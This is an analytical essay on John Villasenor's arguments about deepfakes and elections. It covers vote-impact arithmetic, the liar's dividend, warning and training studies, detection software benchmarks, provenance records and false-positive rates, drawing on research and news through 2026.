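# John Villasenor on deepfakes, synthetic media and the future of truth

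## Villasenor's 2019 argument and the threat to elections

John Villasenor is a professor of public policy, electrical engineering, management and law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He has written and spoken about deepfakes since early 2019, when the word was too new to be in Merriam-Webster's dictionary, and much of that work concerns elections.

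Villasenor set out his general argument in February 2019 in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and the uncertain future of truth*. In June, Brookings' *Deepfakes, social media, and the 2020 election* applied it to the coming presidential race. He covered the same ground in an interview that Brookings (2019) released as a podcast on August 16, which contains some of his plainest statements. In November 2020 he turned to disinformation more broadly in Brookings' *How to deal with AI-enabled disinformation*, which is about falsehoods that do their damage before anyone can correct them, such as a false report on Election Day that polling stations have closed. The latest of the main texts is an interview of October 30, 2024, USA Today's *Can legislation combat the surge of non-consensual deepfake porn?* (2024), which discusses politics only in an illustration with a worked numerical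 example.

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Villasenor's 2019 definition covered only video, which would now leave out a cloned voice on the telephone. Synthetic media includes any image, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive. The difference matters when people count cases, because a campaign advertisement with an AI-generated skyline is synthetic media but not a deepfake. Not every deepfake is harmful. Villasenor's usual example is the talking Salvador Dalí that a Florida art museum uses to teach visitors about the painter.

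In 2019 most deepfakes began with real footage. Face-swapping puts one person's face onto another person's head, frame by frame. Lip-syncing keeps the original face and redraws the mouth to fit new audio, which may come from an impersonator or a voice-cloning program. These edits could leave visible flaws. In January 2020, Villasenor discussed on CNN a fake in which Boris Johnson seemed to endorse Jeremy Corbyn, his rival for prime minister, according to UCLA's Luskin School of Public Affairs. He pointed to "subtle differences between the audio and the mouth movements", which viewers would notice only if they looked carefully.

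Newer systems can produce a picture or clip from a typed description, with no footage to start from. In 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested whether popular chatbots would produce images that carry false election claims. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some still did so within weeks of the November vote. That August, while the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel was on his summer break, NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* described AI-made videos of him commenting on the president and on a Senate candidate. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook engineer turned whistleblower, said that an information operation of a quality that was impossible in 2016 is now "super, super cheap", according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

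In February 2019, Villasenor described two harms of deepfakes. They make fiction look like fact by exploiting people's trust in their own eyes, and as people learn that deepfakes exist, they also begin to doubt genuine videos. He proposed detection software, existing law and better public awareness as responses, but called none of them a perfect solution. His discussion of elections mainly concerns the first harm, with voters believing that a fabricated event was real.

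### How a fake could cost a candidate votes

In his June 2019 Brookings commentary, Villasenor wrote that anyone with a computer, internet access and few scruples could make a deepfake. A person acting alone might post a clip and hope that it spreads. A foreign state might plan for months, produce several high-quality fakes and time their release. Campaign staff might encourage others to make fakes of the opponent, while keeping enough distance for their own candidate to deny involvement.

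In the August Brookings podcast, Villasenor said he worried more about campaigns encouraging supporters, with "sort of a wink and a nod", to make deepfakes than about campaigns commissioning them. If tens of millions of people back a candidate, a few will want to make a deepfake of the opponent even without encouragement. He expected the most prominent races to attract the most deepfakes.

Making a deepfake takes some time and work, but sharing it takes almost none, and social media companies have built their services around views, likes and shares. Villasenor thought that with good planning and some luck, a clip could reach millions of people. He said in the podcast that partisans might amplify a video they know is fake because it suits their aims.

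A deepfake "doesn't need to convince everyone who sees it", Villasenor wrote; it only has to damage the candidate's credibility among enough voters to make a difference. Experts can quickly spot tampering in all but the most sophisticated deepfakes, but some viewers never hear their findings and others do not want to. A fake that plays on what some people already suspect about a candidate can seem plausible to them even if everyone else finds it absurd.

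This is hard to dispute for close elections, but the people readiest to believe the worst of a candidate are mostly people who were never going to vote for that candidate. A fake that feeds existing suspicion will therefore find many of its believers among people whose votes it is unlikely to change. The votes at stake belong to waverers and to lukewarm supporters who might stay at home, so the number of people who believed a clip is a poor guide to how many of these voters it reached.

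The last step in the argument is that deepfakes differ from earlier political lies, which were claims about somebody. A voter who heard that a senator had insulted veterans could at least ask who was there. A deepfake seems to answer that question by showing the senator's own face and voice. In Villasenor's phrase, the targets become "agents of their own subversion".

This seems the most distinctive part of the account, and it depends heavily on the fake looking real. Once viewers recognise a clip as synthetic, they have no reason to think the senator confirmed anything, and the clip is closer to a hostile cartoon. Villasenor said in the podcast that a fake can be powerful even when the viewer knows it is fake, because images are powerful. That may be right, but it is a different mechanism, and he gave no measure of its strength.

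Villasenor's best-known example in 2019 was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that spread on social media in late May. Someone had slowed it down, without using AI, so that she seemed to slur her words. Villasenor wrote that it "wasn't even technically a deepfake", and took it as a sign of how effective even rudimentary edits could be. The video is good evidence that a crude fake can spread and leave an impression, but weaker evidence about elections. Villasenor himself asked, while discussing platform rules, whether it was related to an election in the first place. And if slowing down a video is enough to leave a false impression, better AI software may add less to the danger than its realism suggests.

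### The 500,000 viewers

In the 2024 interview, quoted in Movieguide's *Can Legislation Stop Deepfake Porn?*, Villasenor used a hypothetical deepfake of a politician to show how a correction can reach fewer people than the fake. In his example, 500,000 people see the deepfake in the days before anyone identifies and removes it. Perhaps 50,000 of them later read that it was fake, which leaves 450,000 who never heard the correction and "maybe believed it was real".

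The figures are hypothetical and the subtraction is sound. Villasenor did not say that 450,000 people were deceived, still less that 450,000 votes moved. To get from his figure to an election result takes several more quantities:

votes lost = uncorrected viewers × share who vote in that race × share of those who believe the clip × share of believers whose vote it changes

None of these shares is known for his example, so the values below are invented to illustrate the calculation. If half of the 450,000 vote in the race, a high estimate for a clip that circulates nationally, that is 225,000 voters. If a fifth of them believe the clip, that is 45,000 people. If one in fifty of those believers drops the candidate because of it, the candidate loses 900 votes. The margin shifts by 900 if those voters stay home and by 1,800 if they all switch to the opponent.

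A loss of 1,800 votes could decide a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Few statewide contests are nearly that close, and in most of them 1,800 votes would not change the result. But the estimate depends heavily on the share of believers who change their vote, which is also the hardest share to measure. If the clip changes the vote of one believer in five, the loss is 9,000 votes.

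The fake may still have affected the votes of some of the 50,000 who learned the truth, since some may have voted before they learned it and others may have kept the bad impression anyway. A fake can also backfire. Voters who find out may turn against the campaign they hold responsible, which would offset some of the fake's effect.

### Elections from 2020 to 2026

Villasenor said in Defense One's *How Deepfakes Could Disrupt the 2020 US Election* (2019) that he expected deepfakes to be "a feature of the 2020 elections in some way", adding that "their shadow will be long". Because he said "in some way", a few parodies would be enough to make the forecast correct. He was even more cautious in the August podcast. When the host said that deepfakes would clearly appear in 2020 and asked how common they would be, Villasenor replied that it was hard to tell in advance.

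The stronger reading of Villasenor's argument, that deepfakes would do real damage in 2020, proved wrong. João Paulo Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, tried to explain why malicious political deepfakes had not affected the vote. He thought the warnings had helped to produce more active social networks, new laws and a more alert public, and he added that AI tools were still hard to get. That last point is hard to reconcile with Villasenor's claim that anyone with a computer could make a deepfake, though perhaps anyone could make a poor one. The rest of the explanation reflects well on people who gave warnings, including Villasenor, but it is difficult to test because nobody can rerun 2020 without the warnings. Meneses cautioned against assuming that the same formula would work elsewhere.

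By 2024 the tools were much easier to use. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined every case in WIRED's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of it to read out what he typed. For each of the deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, such as by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

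The review undermines the idea that deceptive clips in 2024 usually required AI. The Pelosi video had already pointed in that direction, but the review was closer to a systematic check. Its database of known cases leaves out any that journalists failed to notice, which may include the most successful deceptions. And although one clip might cost only a few hundred dollars to make without AI, a thousand at that price would cost hundreds of thousands, so cheap generation should make the most difference when someone wants many clips.

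Soon afterwards, the Hungarian campaign produced a case that closely fits the 2019 definition. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, political director to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, posted a fabricated video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to talk of cutting pensions. Much as Villasenor had described, the target seemed to confirm the damaging claim himself. However, Balázs Orbán had no deniability, because he had posted the video under his own name. The posting shows that a fabricated video was used in the campaign, but not how many Hungarians believed it or voted differently because of it.

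In the United States, spending on political advertisements that used AI rose sharply for the midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, reported in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) that $80 million had been spent on at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September. Its mid-October release, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), put the spending at $137 million. Xinhua reported that the count had reached 220 advertisements by then, and that spending in the whole 2024 cycle had been only $50,000. The project thought its own figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to spot. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave the total after the vote and attributed 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated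 groups.

These counts cover all synthetic media, not only deepfakes, but many of the reported examples are deepfakes. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another put James Fishback, who was running in the Republican primary for governor of Florida, at a party with Iranian leaders who attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described others with defaced Bibles and upscale dinners. Few viewers probably mistook the scimitar scene for news footage. Less outlandish videos are more likely to deceive, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

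In 2019 Villasenor played down the risk that campaigns would commission their own fakes and worried instead about supporters acting on a hint. In 2026, however, campaigns and allied groups paid for AI-generated attacks and ran them as advertising. In June, *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) examined several such ads that a conservative nonprofit had released in Texas against Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. Paid promotion also makes the second step of Villasenor's account depend much less on luck, since a group that buys airtime does not have to hope that a clip goes viral. Foreign states were active too, though not always with video. Ahmed recounted that, shortly before the midterms, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write articles under the names of seven invented reporters and had tried to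 place almost 100 of these articles in real news outlets.

Deepfakes have become a regular feature of American campaigns, six years later than forecast, but the evidence on whether they change votes is much poorer. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect was "yet to be seen". A month later, Javaid (2026) gave a verdict in the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, had won his seat. Republicans, whose side had run most of the AI advertisements, had lost up and down the ballot, and their strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

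Those results make it unlikely that deepfakes had an effect large enough to outweigh everything else that moved voters in 2026, but they cannot rule out a small one. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a heavy national defeat for one party would hide a gain of a few thousand votes in any single state. To find an effect of that size, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see a given fake, ideally assigned to the two groups at random. For Villasenor's June 2019 argument to hold, deepfakes need only shift a few thousand votes in one close race.

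## Doubt about genuine video and the call for public awareness

The second harm Villasenor described, doubt about genuine videos, can happen without a fake. He discussed it in a Cape Cod radio interview, CAI's *Algorithms Could Help Ferret Out "Deepfakes"* (2019). He said that visual imagery had carried "a veneer of reliability" until then, and that everyone would have to recalibrate.

This loss of trust can happen without anyone intending it. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) recount a case in which Pennsylvania police accused a woman of faking a video of high-school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". According to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*, so many AI-generated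 videos circulated during the Iran war of 2026 that people also took real ones for fakes, including one from the Israeli prime minister.

The liar's dividend, the term in that entry's title, is narrower than general distrust. It is the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake, which the existence of deepfakes makes plausible. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in their work on deepfakes. Villasenor's Brookings texts of 2019 and 2020 describe the general distrust but do not use the term. A separate Brookings report on deepfakes and the 2020 election came closer to the idea, warning that candidates would be able to dismiss accurate but embarrassing recordings. Its examples included Mitt Romney's 2012 remark that 47% of the population was happy to depend on the government. Nobody disputed that recording at the time, but a campaign in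 2020 could have pointed to deepfake technology to do so.

Donald Trump tried the tactic in 2024, when he accused Kamala Harris's campaign of posting AI-generated images of large rally crowds. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* says the claim was baseless and the photograph authentic, and suggests that he may have been preparing to claim voter fraud later. Anyone who had been in the crowd could contradict him. A politician may therefore call an image fake even when it is easy to verify, though this episode does not show whether Trump gained anything by doing so.

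### Whether crying fake pays

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, studied that question in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which four politicians, two from each party and none still in office, had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two experiments others watched it on video. The researchers then attributed a reply to the politician. In one version he said that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation, and in another he blamed his opponents. In four experiments, a comparison group saw no reply.

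When a scandal was reported in writing, falsely calling the report misinformation raised support for the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of the people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim of misinformation. Averaged over the four experiments, the two versions of the claim raised support by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate effect for a single short statement. Even people who favoured the other party became somewhat less hostile.

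The lie mostly failed against video, succeeding in one of four attempts. Neither version helped the politician in the first experiment. When Schiff and colleagues repeated it in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, and the other version again had no effect. The obvious explanation is that people find it hard to disbelieve something they have just watched, but some of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. A politician facing a video had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, while a politician facing a written report only had to call the story false, which is easier to accept.

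Another result casts doubt on how much of the dividend has to do with deepfakes. In the one experiment without a silent comparison group, about 3,000 people read an apology, a flat denial or a claim of misinformation. The claim of misinformation earned more support than the apology, but its lead over the flat denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians were issuing flat denials long before anyone could fake a video. The experiment cannot show whether the dividend was always about this size or whether flat denials also work better now that people expect misinformation.

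Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologised.

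That is a large difference, but some of it probably comes from the harm done by apologizing, which confirms that the politician was drunk at work. The researchers' analysis supports this, since they attributed only about a sixth of the effect to a stronger belief that someone had manipulated the video. The choice of scandal may also have made the lie more effective, because after the slowed-down Pelosi video of 2019, a politician who claims that someone doctored a slurring clip can cite a precedent.

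Grohmann and colleagues ran their experiment in early 2024, so both sets of results come from audiences who had seen few convincing AI-generated videos. In the first American experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022, that share had fallen to 8%. In a Brookings commentary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues suggested that false claims that real videos are deepfakes might become more effective as awareness grows. The finding that video resists such claims is therefore a poor basis for confidence that it still does in late 2026.

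The same experiments are mildly reassuring about Villasenor's broader worry. A single false claim of fakery did not lower trust in the media compared with silence in the American studies, or with an apology in the German one. However, trust was already low, so it had little room to fall. In the American comparison groups, between 23% and 33% of people said they trusted the media.

### Villasenor's advice to viewers

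Villasenor turned to public awareness because he expected detection software to miss some deepfakes and legal remedies to come too late. In the August 2019 Brookings podcast, he said that people need to "unlearn" the childhood lesson that seeing is believing. He advised viewers who see a video of a candidate saying something very uncharacteristic not to assume it is real, and to do a quick internet search to find out whether anyone has raised doubts. In his February Brookings commentary, he had written that reliable evidence about a high-profile suspected deepfake would usually emerge within days or even hours.

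In the February commentary, Villasenor presents awareness as both the remedy for deception and the cause of his second harm, distrust of genuine video, without reconciling the two claims. They are compatible only if awareness means more than knowing that fakes exist, because that knowledge alone is a reason to doubt every video equally. Checking a particular clip can show whether it is real, so most of the value of Villasenor's advice lies in searching for information about the clip.

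His cue for when to search is less reliable than it seems. Two months earlier, he had argued that the most dangerous fakes exploit what people already suspect about a candidate. Those people will find such a fake in character and see no reason to check it. Genuine scandals, by contrast, often make news because the behaviour is surprising.

Viewers' politics also affect what they consider in character. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a tweet in Sudan that carried an AI-generated recording. Of these replies, 37% expressed distrust of the source, 15% expressed support for the subject of the recording, and only 10% mentioned AI.

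A search may also find nothing to confirm or refute a clip in the first hours after it appears, whether it is real or fake. Suspending judgement is then sensible, but it is harder on the eve of an election than Villasenor's "quick internet search" suggests.

### Warnings and training

Whether public awareness helps depends on whether it improves discernment, the ability to tell real video from fake. Discernment is easy to confuse with a general fall in belief. Suppose a viewer watches 50 genuine clips and 50 fakes. If a warning leads the viewer to believe five fewer of each, belief has fallen but discernment has not improved.

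| | Genuine clips believed | Fakes believed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 25 |
| After training that improves discernment | 40 | 15 |
| After a warning that lowers all belief | 30 | 15 |

The viewer believes ten fewer fakes in both of the lower rows, so the training and the warning would look equally successful in an experiment that showed people only fakes. But the warned viewer also believes ten fewer genuine clips, so the gap between genuine and fake clips believed stays at 15, while the training raises it to 25.

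Ternovski and colleagues found results similar to those in the bottom row. In the first of two experiments in 2020, they filmed an actor as a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Nearly 1,400 people watched either the real film or a deepfake version, and half of each group saw a warning above it that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the clip was a deepfake. The warning raised their suspicion of the fake by 0.5 points and of the real film by 0.73. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and the results gave no sign that the warning helped people tell real from fake.

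The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican. Of those given no warning, 24% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35% of those who were warned. The warning also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

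Romney's promise was real, but it was the kind of uncharacteristic statement that Villasenor told viewers to distrust. Someone who followed only the first half of his advice would have wrongly doubted the clip, although a search might have turned up the old debate. The experiment gave participants a reason to doubt the clip but no way to check it, so it is stronger evidence against warnings alone than against Villasenor's full advice. Ternovski and colleagues cautioned against applying the result to every way of informing people. The warning in their experiment appeared directly above the clip, and they did not test how long its effect would last.

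Training people to look for specific flaws seems to do better. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, using still images instead of video. People with no training correctly identified 61% of the fakes. A written list of common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised that to 69%, and the same list with example pictures raised it to 74%. A spotting game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

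Geissler and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that their lessons maintained trust in real images. People who saw the example pictures recognised 80% of the genuine images, while people without training recognised 84%. The statistical test was inconclusive, and the result was compatible with anything from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of nine.

Even a loss of four points could matter outside the laboratory. Two-thirds of the images in the experiment were fake, but suppose that someone scrolls past 1,000 images and only 50 are fake. At the measured rates, the training would help that person catch six or seven more fakes but also lead them to reject about 38 more genuine pictures. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Two weeks later, the trained groups in the experiment were no longer significantly better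 than the untrained one.

Other studies differ on which lessons work. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher described an experiment in which written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes. In May 2026, however, PsyPost reported on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect. The fakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who knew they were fake. That supports Villasenor's remark that a known fake can still be powerful, but it weakens the case for his remedy, because a viewer may follow his advice and still think less of the victim.

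Lists of flaws also go out of date. The Cairo Review article warns that extra fingers and mismatched earrings will soon disappear from deepfakes, giving a false sense of security to people who learned to look for them. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) recommends teaching people to check the source and context of a video as well as its flaws, since a video with no visible flaw may still be fake.

### Who vouches for a recording

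Gavin Wilde, a former White House national security official, would rely mainly on a recording's source to judge whether it is genuine. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but argues for institutional safeguards over digital ones. People have faked photographs and films for as long as these have existed, as he discussed in the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025). He thinks trust in recordings has long depended on institutions as well as on the image. A newspaper photograph, for instance, persuades readers partly because an editor knows who took it and the paper would suffer if it proved false.

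If Wilde is right, people have less to unlearn than Villasenor thought, and his advice should begin with who is vouching for a clip and what that source would lose if it were fake, rather than whether the statement sounds like the candidate. Viewers can ask this even about footage that confirms what they already believe, where Villasenor's cue misses fakes. It would also have helped with the Romney clip, which came from a public debate with an opponent present.

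Villasenor had already suggested part of this approach. In the CAI interview he said that people should judge a video mainly by whether it comes from the internet. That is a question about the source, though "online" is too broad a category to be much use now that broadcasters and anonymous accounts publish on the same platforms. Wilde's approach would also move much of the work from viewers to newsrooms and other bodies that can confirm a recording quickly. There is a little evidence that this helps against the liar's dividend. In one of their experiments, Schiff and colleagues followed a politician's false claim with a fact-check, and his small gain in support disappeared.

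All this assumes that people trust whoever does the checking. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to citizens who distrust the certifier, and that the institutions people would have to rely on are eroding. In the Sudanese comments, many people rejected the fake recording because they distrusted the account that posted it. They were right in that case, but they might have rejected a genuine recording from the same account just as readily.

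## What detection software and platform rules can do

Detection software examines the recording itself, so it could in principle help viewers who trust neither the account that posted a clip nor the people who fact-check it. Villasenor put detection software first among the three remedies in his February 2019 Brookings commentary.

The detectors he described looked for flaws in the way people made deepfakes at the time. A face-swapping program typically produces the new face at a fixed size, then stretches and blends it to fit the head in the original footage. The face can end up sharper or blurrier than the skin and hair around it, and Siwei Lyu's group at the University at Albany trained software to find that mismatch. Edward Delp and colleagues at Purdue University compared frames, because a program that swaps the face one frame at a time may let the lighting on it flicker even though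 the light in the room has not changed. In his CAI interview, Villasenor also mentioned unnatural blinking. Early programs learned faces largely from photographs, in which people's eyes are usually open.

A fully generated video need not have any of these flaws. It has no pasted face, so there is no seam around one, and a system that learns from video also learns how people blink. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate committee in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024) that early text-to-video systems had struggled to keep frames consistent but had improved greatly within a year. Generated video can still contain other statistical traces, but a detector trained only to find seams may miss them.

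### Old detectors and new fakes

Villasenor's first reservation was that even the best detectors would often lag behind the best deepfakes. Alex Engler gave an early example in a 2019 report for Brookings. Within months of the Albany group's work on blinking, new deepfakes no longer had the flaw.

The lag is clearest when researchers test detectors outside the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, along with audio and images, that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. One of their measures was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three freely available video detectors had scored 0.87 to 0.96 on their developers' own test sets, but scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on the 2024 videos. The best commercial detectors correctly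 classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained human analysts would reach at least 90%.

People often submitted these items because they could not tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a typical social media feed. Some of the gap between free and commercial tools came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the settings of a simple open detector and reached 81% accuracy, one point below the best commercial result for images. But when Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents in *Fit for Purpose?*, no academic or government detector scored above 0.75.

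Newer generators have widened the gap again. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent systems to make five-second clips of a single person speaking. They tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on a 2025 set of face-swaps and similar fakes, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on the fully generated clips.

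Retraining recovered much of the loss. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single open-source generator, its score on clips from Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although it had not been trained on any of that system's output. Its score on clips from another commercial system, Kling 3.0, did not improve, and training on a different generator's clips made the detector slightly worse overall.

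Engler's forecast was bleaker than Villasenor's. He wrote that automated detection was "likely to become impossible in the relatively near future", and guessed that this would happen within a decade. He reasoned that developers can use a detector to train a generator, rewarding it whenever the detector fails, and that a fake can in principle be perfect, leaving nothing to detect. If fakes were already perfect, retraining detectors would not help. Detectors do go out of date quickly, as both men expected, but so far the evidence fits Villasenor's view, that detection will lag behind generation, better than Engler's view that it will become impossible.

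Engler's decade runs until 2029, but detectors may fail on shared videos before generators become perfect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies and simulated their spread on social media. In the full simulation, the average share of fakes caught by a group of specially trained detectors fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. A detector that works on the original file may therefore be little use on the copy most people see.

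### What people can see

People were not much better at spotting the new clips. In the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the genuine videos. They had some ability to tell the two apart, even from five seconds of silent footage, because they called only 24% of the genuine videos fake. If they had been guessing, they would have called about the same share of both kinds fake.

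When LTX 2.3, an open-source generator, animated the first frame of a real video, viewers called 25.2% of the results fake, almost the same share as for genuine footage. Yet three of the detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on those same clips. Software can still find traces in a fake that people can't tell from real footage, a possibility that Engler's idea of a "perfect" deepfake leaves out.

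Liang and colleagues found similar limits with their crisis videos. Their reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones.

Farid predicted this in January 2026. He said in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) that people did no better than chance with still images and only slightly better with video, and that "it'll be over" in six months. By mid-June, as he discussed in WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), he no longer trusted his own eyes to verify images or video. He was talking about inspection by eye, not measurement. Farid is also chief science officer of GetReal Security, which sells detection tools, so he has a commercial interest in people relying on software. But the experiments support what he says about detection by eye.

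### Unscanned videos, conflicting verdicts and ignored labels

Villasenor's second reservation was that some deepfakes would reach their audience without passing through any detector. A large platform can scan what its users upload, but not clips on other websites or in encrypted messages. It can recognise copies of a known fake by a digital fingerprint, a method that Farid helped to develop for images of child abuse. But Farid pointed out in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that someone can now generate 100 new versions in 30 seconds. Lin and colleagues also warn that if platforms label only what their tools catch, users may assume that unlabelled videos are genuine.

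He also asked what people should believe when detectors disagree. The best available detectors now disagree often, and which one does better depends on how the fake was made. In tests by Shykula and colleagues, the detector GenD-PE scored 0.77 on clips from Veo 3.1, while PwTF-DVD scored 0.27, meaning it usually rated the genuine videos as more suspicious than the fakes. On clips that the open-source system Wan 2.2 had made from text, PwTF-DVD scored 0.93 and GenD-PE 0.59. A user who did not know which system had made a clip would not know which detector to trust.

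Even two equally good detectors would often conflict. If each were right about 78% of videos and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about a third of them. When they agreed, they would be right about 93% of the time. But detectors that learn from the same collections probably share many errors, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The human analysts who labelled the 2024 collection could look for a video's original source, and could also answer "unknown". When a second person checked a video, the two contradicted each other only 2.1% of the time, with one calling it real and the other fake.

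Fourth, Villasenor wondered whether people would believe a detector over a video. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who watched deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or moral transgressions. The first two used an invented local politician talking over a glass of wine in a bar, according to the supplement to *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper. Even after an explicit warning that the video was fake, many participants relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, including some who accepted the warning. This suggests that getting people to believe a detector is only part of the difficulty.

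The participants knew nothing else about this politician, so the effect may be weaker for a candidate about whom voters already have opinions. But the American and Dutch experiments on political deepfakes had similar results. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, which would help a candidate attacked in September but do very little for one attacked the day before the vote.

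### Provenance records and watermarks

Another approach is to document where a recording came from instead of looking for signs of fakery. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin and later changes. In his testimony, Farid recommended the standard to companies that make generative AI. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the picture or sound that matching software can read.

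Both methods work only if the maker of the camera or generator takes part. A screenshot does not keep the signed record. A watermark may survive copying, but people who run an open-source generator themselves can often switch it off. Coverage is uneven even among commercial systems. In March 2026, Shykula and colleagues used a paid service to get clips without visible watermarks from four of them. Some of those clips may contain hidden marks, but a viewer would need the right software to find them.

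A missing record or watermark is therefore weak evidence that a video is fake or genuine. A valid camera record is more useful, especially to a news organisation that wants to prove where its footage came from, though it cannot show that the caption is true. Engler thought news agencies might adopt such records, but doubted that they would ever cover most of what ordinary people post.

### The cost of false positives

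In the 2024 interview that Movieguide quoted, Villasenor said that detecting 85 or 90% of deepfakes would be "a lot better than detecting zero". He also warned about false positives, in which the software wrongly flags a genuine recording, such as a real speech by a politician. How much this warning matters depends on how rare fakes are.

Villasenor uses the hypothetical example of a detector that catches 90% of fakes. If a platform scanned 1,000,000 videos with it, 1,000 of them were fake, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones, it would catch 900 fakes but also flag 9,990 genuine videos. About eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong. The figures other than the 90% are assumptions made for this report.

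Real detectors may do worse. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026), who work for the detection company BitMind, tested its product on the 2024 videos. The product caught 23.6% of the fakes when they limited false positives to 1%. At its normal setting, it caught 58.2% but also flagged 13.8% of the genuine videos. The table applies those rates to the same imaginary million.

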